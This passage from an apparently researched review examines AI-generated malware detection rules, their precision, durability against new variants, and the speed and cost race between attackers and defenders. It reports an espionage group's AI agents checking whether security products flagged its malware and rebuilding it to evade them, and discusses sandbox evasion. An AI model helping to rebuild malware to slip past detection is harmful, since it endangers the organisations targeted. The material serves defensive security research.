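Individually, 278 of the YARA rules reached a precision of about 98%. But a package apparently counted as malicious if it matched any rule, so the mistakes of several hundred rules added up. Zhang and colleagues don't describe a separate test set for these figures. They report that existing hand-written YARA rules did much worse, but their precision and recall figures for those rules imply about 700 false alarms from 500 legitimate packages, so the comparison isn't reliable.

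Another 65 of the YARA rules matched no malicious package, even though the model had written them from malicious code. The researchers warn that models can produce rules that are too general, fit only one sample, or contain invented content. Models can also perform poorly on long stretches of obfuscated code. Current models probably make fewer syntax errors than GPT-4o, which is now old, but a syntactically valid rule can still be too broad.

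### Giving the model a smaller job

Alibaba Cloud's system relies less on the language model. *LLMDYara*, a talk by Wang, Liu and colleagues at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, describes how ordinary software first extracts strings and decompiled functions from a binary and removes known library code. It then compares what remains with a "billion-scale white database", a very large collection of features from harmless files.

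The language model picks out the distinctive strings from those that remain and explains what the functions do. In one example, it identified seven bytes as the core of a decryption routine and added a comment explaining why. An analyst can check that explanation against the code, whereas a statistical tool that chooses a sequence only because it is common in the samples gives no explanation to check. Depending on how loose the rule should be, the software can also use wildcards for details that may change between versions, such as fixed numbers in the instructions.

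The model sometimes returned its answer in the wrong format or selected unexpected strings, so the team trained it further. If the strings are encrypted and the functions are unreadable, the system can instead use DNAHash, a fingerprint of the file.

The team generated rules from 17,435 samples of 151 families, tested them on 58,156 other samples, and checked for false positives in 2.3 million harmless files, more than a hundred times as many as in the AutoPYara study. A rule that matched none of the 2.3 million would very probably have an actual false positive rate below about 1.3 per million, at least for similar software.

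Other developers also check the model's rules automatically. Trail of Bits' *YARA-X Rule Authoring*, a set of instructions for the coding agent Claude Code, includes one program that looks for mistakes in a rule and another that examines the short fragments a scanner will search for. *Synthesizing Deployable Suricata Rules from Raw Network Traffic* describes a similar system for network traffic rules. An agent repairs any rule that has invalid syntax, misses the malicious traffic it was based on, or matches harmless traffic.

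### Comparing generated rules with human ones

Bertiger, Filar and colleagues made the most direct comparison of AI-generated and human-written rules in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025), though they studied email detection rules rather than YARA rules. They tested ADÉ, an AI agent that writes rules for the email security company Sublime Security. For each test, they removed one human-written rule from the agent's reference material, showed the agent one malicious email that the rule would have caught, and asked it to write a replacement. They then ran both rules on about 45,000 emails from a 14-day period.

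| Totals for 11 pairs of rules | Human rules | Generated rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 3,345 | 740 |
| False alarms | 66 | 16 |
| Precision | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Cost per rule | Not reported | $1.51–5.13 |

The generated rules were as precise as the human-written ones but made less than a quarter as many correct detections. Two of the human rules accounted for most of the difference. The agent did better on emails impersonating the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, where its rule caught 116 and the human rule caught 33, but the agent's Coinbase rule also produced all 16 of its false alarms.

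Bertiger and colleagues call the comparison uneven because the agent worked from a single email, while the human authors drew on a large collection. But a defender who has just found the first copy of a new variant is in much the same position as the agent, so the narrow rules are a realistic sign of what to expect early in an attack.

The researchers' overall score depends only on precision and whether other rules caught the same emails, so a narrow rule can outscore a far more useful one. For fake voicemail messages, the agent's rule scored 0.92 with six correct detections, while the human rule scored 0.83 with 304. The two sets of rules had similar brittleness scores, but the researchers calculated these from the kinds of conditions in each rule and didn't test the rules on altered emails.

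Human-written rules also ranked above generated ones in Meng, Le and colleagues (2026), *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task*. The researchers used a mid-sized open model to write rules in three formats for searching security logs or network traffic, then had GPT-5.6 Sol compare them with existing human-written rules. The human-written rules ranked first in all nine combinations of rule format and type of instructions. The overall scores imply that a human-written rule would beat one from the best generation method in about 73% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

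That method gave the model 15 relevant existing rules as examples. Without examples, the human rule would win about 96% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with three human experts in 77–86% of cases, while the experts agreed with one another in 81–85%. But the researchers based the instructions on the human rules, which gave those rules an advantage. They also didn't measure how many attacks each rule would detect.

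### Checking that a rule can match

Some rules never match anything, as RuleLLM's 65 failures show. The usual check is to scan a malware sample, but many organisations don't want to store live malware. *Aray* (Valente, Júnior and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a rule and builds a file that should trigger it without behaving like malware. For the marmalade rule in the first section, the tool could create a file containing "marmalade.cfg" and bytes that match the rule's byte pattern.

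If a file could match a rule in several ways, a language model can propose one. Ordinary code checks the proposal and builds the file, and YARA then scans it with the original rule. Aray produced a matching file for 406 of 416 public rules. Most of the other ten used features that Aray doesn't support, and two required the whole file to have a particular cryptographic hash, which is impractical to achieve. Before the final run, the researchers had fixed two failures found on these same rules, so the success rate on new rules could be lower.

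An organisation can use these files to check that its scanner loads the right rules, isolates suspicious files and sends alerts. Aray can't show whether a rule detects real malware or avoids false alarms. If a language model invented a constant and built a rule around it, Aray would put that constant in the test file, and the rule would pass.

### Unseen samples and later variants

Researchers often credit a rule with detecting unknown variants if it matches samples that they withheld from the generator. But those samples usually come from the same period as the ones used to generate the rule. To protect users, a rule also has to match variants that attackers make after its release.

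Suppose a defender publishes the toy rule with the condition `2 of them`. The attacker then releases sample D, which renames "plum.dat" and removes "goose lantern". Only "quilt=42" is left, so the rule misses D. If the defender had first tested the rule on a withheld sample with the same strings as C and from the same period, the rule would have matched it, and the test would not have revealed this weakness.

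| Study | Files used to test the generated rules |
|---|---|
| Raff and colleagues | Samples of the same families, and files that VirusTotal had received in the previous 90 days |
| Zhang and colleagues | Other packages from the same groups |
| Wang and colleagues | Other samples of the same families, with no stated division by date |
| Ninan and colleagues | A random quarter of each group |
| Bertiger and colleagues | Emails from one 14-day period |

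None of these tests measured how well a rule matched variants made after it was finished. Zhang and colleagues come closest to claiming they did, reporting that rules based on two packages from each group detected 90% of the group's "unknown variants". But they had grouped the packages by code similarity, so a high detection rate was likely from the start. With a random split like the one Ninan and colleagues used, the generator may even learn from files newer than those in the test.

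*Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) notes that earlier YARA research often ignored how quickly threat information goes out of date. The study instead measures the time between a malware family's public disclosure and the first public rule for it, though a short delay is useful only if the rule still works when it is published.

A more realistic test would generate rules from samples that first appeared before a cut-off date and record how many later samples the rules match each month. A collection like the one Ninan and colleagues used, which covers eight years, would suit this well if the dates are available. The results could still be too optimistic, because the people who wrote the later samples could not have seen the rules and changed their programs in response.

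## Do rules about behaviour outlast rules about bytes?

Rules about behaviour should outlast rules about bytes, because attackers can rewrite a program's code more easily than they can change its behaviour. Rewritten ransomware, for example, still has to open its victim's files and overwrite them.

In a year-long test by Saul and colleagues, behavioural rules outlasted a classifier that relied on static features. By the final month, the classifier was missing about 17% of malware, while the rules, backed by a language model, were missing about 5%. But small monthly updates kept the classifier almost as accurate as the researchers' best system. The rules also failed when a sandbox recorded too little behaviour for them to match.

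### How quickly detectors go out of date

Durability tests have to cover many months, because detectors can age slowly at first. In *EMBER2024* (2025), classifiers built on static features were still accurate on files that first appeared 1 to 12 weeks after the newest file in their training data. Accuracy can fall much further over several years. *LAMDA* (2025) trained four detectors on Android apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later ones. Their accuracy declined, with a sharp drop between 2016 and 2017, but their false positive rate stayed low. Ageing can therefore be hard to notice, because the detector misses more malware without raising more false alarms.

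### From a sandbox report to a rule

Saul and colleagues used a public collection of Windows files that first appeared between September 2019 and September 2020, sorted by month. They obtained sandbox reports for 50,090 malicious and 40,803 harmless files, and removed any information that came from static analysis. They then gave Gemini 3 the reports on the 4,307 malicious files from the first month. For each file, the model identified the behaviours that set the file apart from harmless software and wrote a rule for each one.

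The model wrote 13,998 rules. The researchers kept a rule only if it had no syntax errors, matched the file it came from, and matched none of the 7,006 harmless files from the same month. They also dropped rules that ran too slowly or often failed to run. That left 8,648 rules, or 62%. Many described the same behaviour, so the researchers sorted them into 2,396 groups.

To classify a new file, the software counts the groups that contain at least one matching rule. It treats a file with no such groups as harmless and a file with seven or more as malicious. For a file with one to six groups, the language model uses the sandbox report to classify it.

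The complete system, Trident, takes a majority vote among the rules, the language model and a classifier that uses only static features. To save money, it runs the language model only when the rules and the classifier disagree.

### A year without new training

The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

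Over the year, the static classifier's F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while Trident's was 0.975 at both the start and the end. If a detector raises no false alarms, a score of 0.975 means it catches about 95% of malware, and 0.91 means it catches about 83%. The table shows averages for the whole year.

| Detector | Recall | F1 score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural rules alone | 94.2% | 0.964 | 1.60% |
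| Behavioural rules, with the model deciding unclear cases | 93.6% | 0.966 | 0.24% |
| Neurlux, a neural network trained on sandbox reports | 92.5% | 0.957 | 0.97% |
| Static classifier | 93.6% | 0.966 | 0.10% |
| Static classifier, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.978 | 0.08% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.982 | 0.03% |

The rules and the model together, without the static classifier's vote, had the same average F1 score as the static classifier alone. The classifier was one or two percentage points ahead for the first eight months, but then its score dropped sharply. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) also reports higher F1 scores for static features than for dynamic ones. The case for behavioural rules is therefore strongest when a detector has to go a long time without an update.

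Many defenders don't have to wait that long. When Saul and colleagues retrained the static classifier each month on a random 1% of the previous month's files, it came close to Trident. In this test, 1% was about 66 files a month on average, which an expert could label fairly quickly. A company that receives millions of new files might need to label many more. Trident needs a sandbox report for every file but no new labels.

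Detectors that use behaviour can still become less accurate over time. Neurlux slightly outperformed the rules for the first six months, then fell behind as the malware changed. Saul and colleagues suggest that the rules lasted because a language model has enough general knowledge to ignore coincidences. In one earlier collection of sandbox reports, the word "Spotify" appeared in 3% of files, all of them malicious. A conventional classifier might learn to treat the word as a sign of malware, but a language model can identify it as the name of a music service.

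### New families and new versions of old ones

Saul and colleagues attribute the rules' steady performance to how well the rules detect malware families that weren't in the training data. One such family, fynloski, first appeared four months after training. The static classifier classified one of its files as harmless, but several rules matched the file because it behaved like three older families. The rules, with the model used for unclear cases, missed a smaller share of new families than the classifier did in 11 of the 12 months.

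| Month | Share of malware from new families | Known families missed by rules | Known families missed by static classifier | New families missed by rules | New families missed by static classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3.4% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 24.1% | 50.3% |
| January 2020 | 3.2% | 6.1% | 3.8% | 14.1% | 34.4% |
| May 2020 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| July 2020 | 23.2% | 6.9% | 11.1% | 5.2% | 7.5% |
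| September 2020 | 15.1% | 3.4% | 15.3% | 16.8% | 27.0% |

But the monthly figures suggest that known families contributed more to the rules' advantage than new ones did. The rules' largest advantage on new families came early, when those families made up less than 4% of malware. In September 2020, the static classifier missed about 11.6 percentage points more malware than the rules did, and about 10 of those points came from families in its training data. The classifier failed to detect many newer versions of these families, while the rules still caught nearly all of them. This is good news for defenders facing new variants, but the malware predates today's language models, so people presumably wrote these versions.

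### Why filtering the rules helps

When Gemini classified files directly from their sandbox reports, it wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless ones. Some of the behaviours it cited, such as a change to proxy settings, also occur in harmless programs. A defender can't easily tell this from one file, but can find out by running a rule for that behaviour on thousands of harmless files.

Filtering reduced the average false positive rate to 1.6%. It couldn't remove every bad rule, because a rule that matches none of 7,006 harmless files could still have a false positive rate of about 0.04%, and such errors add up across 8,648 rules. Asking the model about files with only a few matches reduced the rate to 0.24%, and Trident's vote to 0.03%. At that rate, the earlier example with 1% malware would produce about 300 false alarms and 9,640 correct ones per million files.

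### What the 2026 samples can show

The main test used malware from 2019 and 2020, but the language model's training data ran to January 2025. That data might therefore have included information about the test files, or about techniques that became common only after the rules' supposed starting date.

To check for this, Saul and colleagues collected nearly 5,000 malicious files first seen in 2026. A newer version of Gemini with the same training cut-off wrote rules from 4,307 of them. The rules caught 93.9% of the other 589, close to the 94.2% in the main test. The model can evidently write good rules for malware it has never seen.

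This result doesn't show that the rules last, because the model wrote them from malware of the same year as the test files. Running the 2019 rules on the 2026 files would have tested that much better. The researchers also had no new harmless files, so they filtered the 2026 rules against old harmless files and couldn't measure how often the rules would wrongly flag current software.

The malware in the main test predates the rules by years, so attackers had no chance to respond to them either.

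### When the sandbox records too little

A rule can match only what appears in the sandbox report. Most of the malware the rules missed had very short reports, because the program had either crashed or detected the sandbox and hidden its malicious behaviour. Static analysis still works on these files, which is one reason Trident did better than the rules alone.

Estimates of how much malware hides from analysis vary widely. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) cites one study that found techniques aimed at a particular sandbox in only 0.03% of 901,294 files. Another found techniques for detecting virtual machines, the simulated computers that sandboxes usually run on, in 81% of 883 files. The studies measured different things, and neither figure can predict how many files Trident's rules would miss.

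Language models can also help sandboxes record more of what malware does. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called ABLE on 334 malicious files that showed signs of evading analysis. With help from four small open models, the sandbox recorded at least one new behaviour for 264 of the files (79%). A single new behaviour counted as a success, so some of these programs may still have hidden most of what they do.

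Sui and colleagues also report that ABLE made 47% more identifications of malware families than the best existing sandbox. But it made 712 identifications for 334 files, so many files must have received more than one family name. The researchers don't show how many names were correct. The work took about 765 hours on one machine, or roughly ten files a day.

Even an ordinary sandbox run can take five minutes or more. Saul and colleagues therefore expect a working system to use Trident only for files that quicker checks can't settle.

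### Behaviour on real computers

Those remaining files are likely to be harder to detect than the ones in a public collection. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used records of about 26,000 programs running on the computers of an antivirus company's customers. The malicious programs had all got past the company's defences and infected those computers.

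| Detector trained on | Tested on | Malware caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox records | Sandbox records | About 95% |
| Sandbox records | Records from real computers | About 17% |
| Records from real computers | Records from real computers | About 49% |

Better training methods raised the two lower figures only to 22% and 52%. Part of the drop occurred because the files were more difficult. When the researchers adjusted the mix of files in the sandbox test to account for those that earlier checks would have caught, recall fell from 95% to about 60%.

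Much of the rest came from differences between computers. The same program can behave very differently on two machines, while related programs produce nearly identical records in a sandbox. The detectors therefore learned details of the sandbox instead of signs of malware. For example, they treated a very short record as a sign of malware, because many malicious programs stop early when they detect a sandbox. That pattern didn't hold on customers' computers.

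Kaya and colleagues tested older machine-learning methods, so rules written by a language model might do better. Trident also avoids the mismatch between sandboxes and real computers by using sandbox reports throughout. But a user who opens a file can't wait five minutes for a verdict, and Saul and colleagues didn't test their rules on records from real computers.

### Turning threat reports into log rules

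Defenders also search an organisation's computer logs for malicious behaviour. Many write their searches in Sigma, a text format for log rules. Sigma rules often match particular commands, so they can depend on an attacker's exact wording. For instance, "md" and "mkdir" both create a folder in Windows, but a rule that matches only "mkdir" would miss "md". *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023) found that attackers can get past Sigma rules by slightly modifying an attack.

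*From Texts to Rules* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIGMERGE, which writes Sigma rules from published attack reports. The researchers chose Sigma because these reports describe behaviour better than they describe files. More than 94% of the reports in their collection included complete commands, but only 2 of 1,239 public YARA rules could have been written from the corresponding report alone.

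SIGMERGE extracts the commands and identifies the attacker's techniques. It then uses public security databases to write a standard description of the attack, and turns the commands and description into a rule. A small open model with 1.7 billion parameters does the writing. Its extra training includes different commands for the same action.

Cai and colleagues scored the generated rules from 0 to 100 on how closely their structure, search terms and logic matched those of human-written rules. SIGMERGE scored 74.7, while the best general-purpose model scored about 42. SIGMERGE had an advantage because it had trained on other rules from the same public collection.

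The researchers also ran commands on test machines. SIGMERGE's rules missed 24 of 200 altered malicious commands (12%) and flagged 43 of 600 harmless commands that looked similar to malicious ones (7.2%). Ordinary activity would probably cause fewer false alarms, because most of it looks less suspicious. The 12% figure may understate the real miss rate, because the researchers used only altered commands that the human-written rules covered. An attacker could choose a command that neither SIGMERGE's rules nor the human-written ones would catch.

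In a separate test on ten real reports, SIGMERGE took 12 to 20 seconds per case and its rules detected eight of the attacks. One rule was too strict, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the attack in the other case. Cai and colleagues have had four generated rules accepted into the official Sigma collection, but they still require a person to review every rule before use.

### Inferring behaviour from code

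capa, the tool that infers a program's abilities without running it, offers a way to write rules about behaviour without needing a sandbox for each new file. Experts have to write its rules by hand, which limits what it can recognise. Petingola, Ding and colleagues, in *Supplier-Independent Capability Verification of Software and Firmware with AI-Driven ATT&CK Mapping*, had language models write capa rules from sandbox findings and public documentation. Each rule covers an entry in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques.

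GPT-5 produced 262 valid rules covering 120 broad techniques, compared with 148 existing rules covering 81. (The paper's abstract describes the increase from 148 to 262 as techniques, but these figures count rules, many of which cover subdivisions of the same technique.)

Despite their greater number, the generated rules didn't work well. The researchers tested them on 878 programs, most of them malicious. The best set, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged an F1 score of only 0.51 against the expert rules' findings. The generated rules also found at most 19% of the techniques a sandbox had reported, averaged across techniques. The expert rules did no better, at 13%, probably because a sandbox and a code scanner find different evidence.

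The accuracy of Gemini's rules varied widely by technique. The rules exactly matched the combined expert and sandbox findings on which programs read the Windows registry, a database of system settings, or shut down the computer. For 19 other techniques, they made no correct detections. Many of these techniques were ways of avoiding detection, and they were also rare in the test files.

Petingola and colleagues then hid a known backdoor in a legitimate automotive program. Each model's rules flagged three of ten categories of suspicious capability, while the expert rules flagged one. But the researchers give no results for the same program without the backdoor, so some matches may have come from the program's legitimate code.

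## Can defenders' automation match attackers' in time and cost?

The longer a detection rule keeps working, the more time defenders have to write the next one. How much time they need depends on how fast attackers can rebuild their malware, but there seem to be no public measurements of both rebuilding speed and rule-writing speed for the same malware. In a simple model, an attacker who rebuilds every two hours goes undetected most of the time if defenders take a day to write a rule that stops only one version. Defenders could avoid this by writing broader rules or responding within an hour. They can't afford to have an AI agent study every file, which would cost millions of dollars a day.

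### Why no detector is perfect

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued that no program can examine every other program and say without error which ones are viruses. Cohen counted any program that infects other programs as a virus. Suppose somebody has a detector, D, that is always right. A programmer could then write this program:

```
if D reports that this program is a virus:
    do nothing
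otherwise:
    infect another program
```

If the detector D classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, so it isn't one. If D classifies the program as harmless, the program infects another program, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so no detector can always be right. Cohen used similar arguments to show that no program can always determine whether two altered copies of a virus are equivalent, and that a detector that watches a program's behaviour can't always be right either.

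The argument is sound, but antivirus companies don't need a perfect detector. Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the result rules out only a detector that always finishes and is right about every possible program. A detector could still be right nearly all the time. The result also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. On a real computer, a detector could in principle simulate a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state, but this is impractical because even 16 kilobytes of memory have 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

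Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many others, as real detectors do. Cohen also noted that for any particular virus, some detector can catch it, and for any particular detector, some virus can get past it. This describes the contest between attackers and defenders fairly well, but it leaves out how long each step takes and what it costs.

Defenders can also limit the harm a program does without deciding whether it is malicious. Evans gives the example of redirecting a program's file changes to temporary copies that disappear when the program ends. This would stop a virus from spreading but also stop a word processor from saving a letter. The difficulty is separating harmful actions from useful ones, and Evans sees no theoretical reason why a behavioural detector couldn't do that perfectly if somebody could define malicious behaviour precisely enough.

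### How an attacker can force mistakes

In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) studied a problem closer to automated rule writing. They looked at algorithms that learn signatures by finding byte patterns shared by several samples of an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a security flaw. Some look for one long pattern and others for many short ones. The researchers proved that, under common assumptions, an adversary can force any such algorithm to make at least a certain number of mistakes.

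An invented example, much simpler than the paper's mathematics, shows how this can happen. Suppose an algorithm's rule requires every string that all the samples so far have in common. The first sample contains eight strings, and the attack needs only one of them. Each time the attacker releases a version without one of the other seven, the rule misses that version, and the algorithm then removes the missing string from the rule. After seven such versions, the rule contains only the string that the attack needs, and the attacker has no more strings to drop.

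A looser rule would miss fewer versions but might flag more harmless files. The algorithm does badly only because the attacker controls most of its training data. Venkataraman and colleagues extend their result to signatures based on other properties that an attacker can manipulate, and describe conditions that weaken the limits. Rules about behaviour that an attack requires should therefore be harder to exploit in this way.

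Like Cohen's argument, the result doesn't involve time. Seven missed versions in a year might be tolerable, while seven in a day could leave victims unprotected for most of that day. In practice, the outcome depends on how quickly the attacker produces new versions and the defender corrects mistakes.

### The case of GTG-20006

The program in Cohen's argument consults the detector before deciding what to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group that automated a practical version of this. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, and rebuilt it if they had. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, used Claude models in operations against governments and defence organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reports linking the group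 to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group.

Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past traditional detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them. This warning applies to defenders who rely on static detections alone, so the case is not evidence that behavioural rules would fail in the same way.

Anthropic's report on the campaign names seven pieces of malware for Windows, Android and iOS, and describes the theft of mailboxes, identity records and drone technology. It also says that Microsoft published its own account of one delivery method in July 2026. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes organisations that appeared in the group's planning and reconnaissance, so the attackers may not have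 broken into all of them.

The account omits the figures needed to test the claim about speed: how long a rebuild took, how many rebuilds there were, how long each version remained undetected, and the detection rates of any security product. Elsewhere, Anthropic says without qualification that AI has shifted the cost back onto defenders, a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical misuse, so the report doesn't show how many other groups work this way.

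### A model of the race

The following model is only an illustration, and its inputs are invented. Suppose an attacker takes *a* hours to rebuild a program, and needs *k* rebuilds to get past one detection rule. Defenders then take *d* hours to get a new rule working. If both sides start work as soon as the other succeeds, defenders detect the malware for *ka* hours, then miss it for *d* hours, and the cycle starts again:

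share of time detected = ka / (ka + d)

| Hours per rebuild (a) | Hours per new detection (d) | Rebuilds needed to escape a rule (k) | Share of time detected | Length of each undetected period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336 | 24 | 1 | 93% | 24 hours |
| 2 | 24 | 1 | 8% | 24 hours |
| 2 | 24 | 20 | 63% | 24 hours |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 1 hour |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 98% | 1 hour |

In the first row, an attacker needs two weeks to rebuild a program by hand. The share is then 93% for defenders who respond in a day, even if each rule stops only one version. If AI cuts the rebuild to two hours and the defenders change nothing, the share falls to 8%. They can recover most of the loss either by writing rules that last for 20 rebuilds or by responding in an hour.

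The share depends only on how *ka* compares with *d*, so defenders don't have to rebuild their rules as fast as attackers rebuild malware. If attackers rebuild ten times faster, defenders can keep the same share by writing rules that last for ten times as many rebuilds, or by responding ten times faster. They could also combine the two, with rules that last for five times as many rebuilds and a response that takes half the time.

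Similar shares of undetected time can mean very different things for a victim. In the third row, the attacker gets one undetected day every 64 hours, and in the fourth, one undetected hour every three. If a new detection also stops malware already running on the victim's computer, an attacker who needs several hours to find and copy valuable files would do much better with the full day. Anthropic describes another attack in which suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Against attackers that fast, cutting the response time from 24 hours to one could matter more than the similar percentages suggest.

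The model leaves out several things that could change the result. It assumes attackers learn of a detection at once, but they may take a while to notice. On the other hand, they could prepare the next version before they need it, which would make *a* much shorter than the time a rebuild takes. Rebuilding may also get harder as defenders collect more rules, because each new version has to evade all of them. The model also treats all defenders as one, although a version that one product detects may get past another.

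### How long detections take in practice

The model's *d* starts when attackers release a new version, but most measurements start when someone uploads the file to VirusTotal. The seven-day median wait applies only to files that every engine missed at first, which made up about 0.3% of all new files. Van Liebergen and colleagues excluded another 37,000 files from the calculation because they changed status within five minutes.

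Among malware families with more than 10,000 files, engines initially missed an average of 0.59% of each family's files, but they missed between 3.6% and 9.5% in the ten families with the highest rates. An attacker who keeps changing a program could easily produce malware that resembles these ten families more than the average one.

*EMBER2024* also includes 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged at first, but that at least five unrelated products flagged in a second scan at least 30 days later. The paper describes such complete misses as rare. Because of the gap between scans, the data can't show whether detection took an hour or a month.

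In *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*, Haq, Abhishta and colleagues (2024) took 1,500 recent samples from MalwareBazaar, a site where researchers share malware, and retrieved each sample's VirusTotal results daily for 90 days. On the first day, an average of about 64% of antivirus engines detected each sample. This rose to almost 69% over 30 days and then hardly changed.

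The small rise probably understates how much engines improve after malware first appears. Contributors submitted the samples to MalwareBazaar between 10 and 17 November 2023, but the daily checks began on 21 November, so the study missed at least the first four days after submission, when companies may have added many of their detections. The study does show that detection improved little after the checks began.

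The choice of product mattered more than a month of updates. In a larger set of 635,000 samples, Haq and colleagues found that the median engine detected 72% of malware from the 20 most common families, while nine of the 87 averaged more than 95%. Combining engines also caught more malware, with the best balance at three to seven engines. But the researchers tested no harmless files, so they couldn't measure the extra false alarms that several engines would cause.

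VirusTotal's engines can also differ from the versions that companies install on customers' computers. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) describes a system that blocks most new threats on the customer's computer and queries a cloud service about the few it can't classify. Microsoft claimed that the service could return a verdict within milliseconds. The claim is old and comes with no accuracy figures, but the system shows that defenders don't always need to write and distribute a new signature before they can block a file.

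### What a one-hour response would require

Once a company has singled out a suspicious file, the tools described in earlier sections could produce and check a rule in about 40 minutes. GPT-6 Astra averaged 18 minutes per binary in SRE-Bench, and AutoYara took less than two minutes to write a rule. Checking for false alarms might be the slowest step. At the speed Alvarez measured for YARA-X, one machine would take about 33 hours to scan the 2.3 million harmless files that Alibaba Cloud used, but 100 machines could do it in 20 minutes.

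This estimate is optimistic because none of these studies timed the whole process. It allows no time for an agent's refusals, a failed rule or a person's review. It also leaves out the tradeoff between speed and coverage. A rule written within an hour usually has to rely on one or two samples, so it may be too narrow to match the malware after the next rebuild. A defender could release a narrow rule first and replace it with a broader one as more samples arrive, which would keep *d* short and still allow a higher *k* later.

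Finding the file can take much longer than all the later steps combined. Files took a median of 4.4 hours to get from customers' computers to VirusTotal, but the mean was 21 days because 12% of them arrived at least three months after they first appeared on a customer's computer. If defenders needed 4.4 hours to get a file and 40 minutes to produce a rule, the attacker who rebuilds in two hours would be detected 28% of the time with *k* = 1 and 89% with *k* = 20.

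Targeted attacks can stay hidden for far longer. More than half of high-severity incidents in organisations went unnoticed for over 90 days in 2025, according to Kaspersky figures in CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского»: в 2025 году свыше половины инцидентов высокой критичности в организациях* (2026). The figure covers whole incidents, some of which may have involved no new malware. But if a malicious file did go unnoticed for 90 days, even a rule that kept working through 20 two-hour rebuilds, or 40 hours, would detect it for less than 2% of that time. Writing rules faster would hardly help in such a case, and noticing the attack sooner would help far more.

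A finished detection also has to reach the victim's computer. Anthropic reports that some of GTG-20006's malware was designed to stop security updates on infected machines. A new signature could reach all other computers within minutes and still not help those victims.

### The cost of examining every file

Examining 732,000 files a day with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $9.9 million a day, or $3.6 billion a year, at SRE-Bench's average price of $13.50 per binary. At 18 minutes per file, about 9,150 runs would have to be in progress at any time. Not all of these files were new, so a defender would not need to analyze every one.

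| Files examined in depth | Files per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| All files flagged by at least one VirusTotal engine | 732,000 | $9.9 million |
| Only those new to VirusTotal | 515,000 | $7.0 million |
| Only new files without a known family name | About 195,000 | $2.6 million |
| One file from each family | About 93 | $1,260 |

Newer counts give similar costs. Kaspersky's products detected an average of 522,000 new malicious files a day in 2026, as CNews reported in *Решения «Лаборатории Касперского» ежедневно обнаруживают 522 тыс. новых вредоносных файлов* (2026). Examining them all would cost about $7.0 million a day. AV-TEST's *Malware* reports more than 450,000 a day, including potentially unwanted programs, which would cost at least $6.1 million a day to examine.

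The price per file is uncertain because it covers only Astra's gradable runs, and real malware may be simpler or more complicated than the benchmark's programs. But even at $0.90 per file, the lowest average that Spence and colleagues reported for a small program, analyzing 732,000 files a day would cost about $660,000. Defenders would also have to pay to analyze some harmless files.

The last row of the table shows how much defenders can save by grouping similar files before they analyse any. Van Liebergen and colleagues tested a simple method that groups files that share one property, such as VirusTotal's structural hash. It sorted all 235 million files from the year in 15 hours. It also helped them find 190,000 files that no engine had flagged but that were probably malicious, because most other files in their groups were.

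Analyzing one file per family is too few because a family's programs can change a great deal over time, but analyzing even ten from each would cost only about $12,600 a day. The danger is that AI-written variants will look too different for the software to group, as happened with most of Hortea and colleagues' deliberately varied versions.

Those versions cost the researchers $0.73 each to produce. At $13.50 per analysis, a defender would have to cover about 19 versions with each analysis to match the attacker's spending. For a program that cost $0.90 to analyse, two would be enough. Defenders may be able to afford to outspend a single attacker because they can divide the cost among many customers, but they can't pay $13.50 to analyse every version.

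Paying for more model reasoning may help defenders less than it helps attackers. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared offensive and defensive security agents by cost as well as success. It reports that when agents investigated security alerts, success depended more on disciplined tool use and selective searching than on the reasoning budget alone. Reverse engineering seems to be different, since more effort greatly improved Astra's results on SRE-Bench. Defenders may therefore get the most from an expensive model by saving it for unfamiliar programs and searching their records with cheaper methods.

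### Testing before release and sharing afterwards

Attackers move last, so they can test a new version against existing detections before they use it, while defenders can't test a rule against versions that don't exist yet. Van Liebergen and colleagues note that malware developers often upload their work to VirusTotal and revise it until no engine flags it. An attacker also needs only one version that gets past the product on the target's computer, and can discard the rest.

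Testing malware in public can expose it to defenders, though. VirusTotal shares uploaded files with security companies, and researchers have used its feed to find malware that was still in development. Of the new malicious files that appeared both on VirusTotal and on computers belonging to the security vendor's customers, 39% reached VirusTotal first. Not all of these were uploaded by their developers as tests, but each gave defenders a chance to prepare a detection before the file reached those customers.

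Defenders' main advantage is that they can use one discovery to protect everyone. Microsoft describes using what it learns from the first attack to protect other customers who may encounter the same or similar malware. A company that protects a billion devices can spend far more on one analysis than the first victim could, because the cost per device is tiny.

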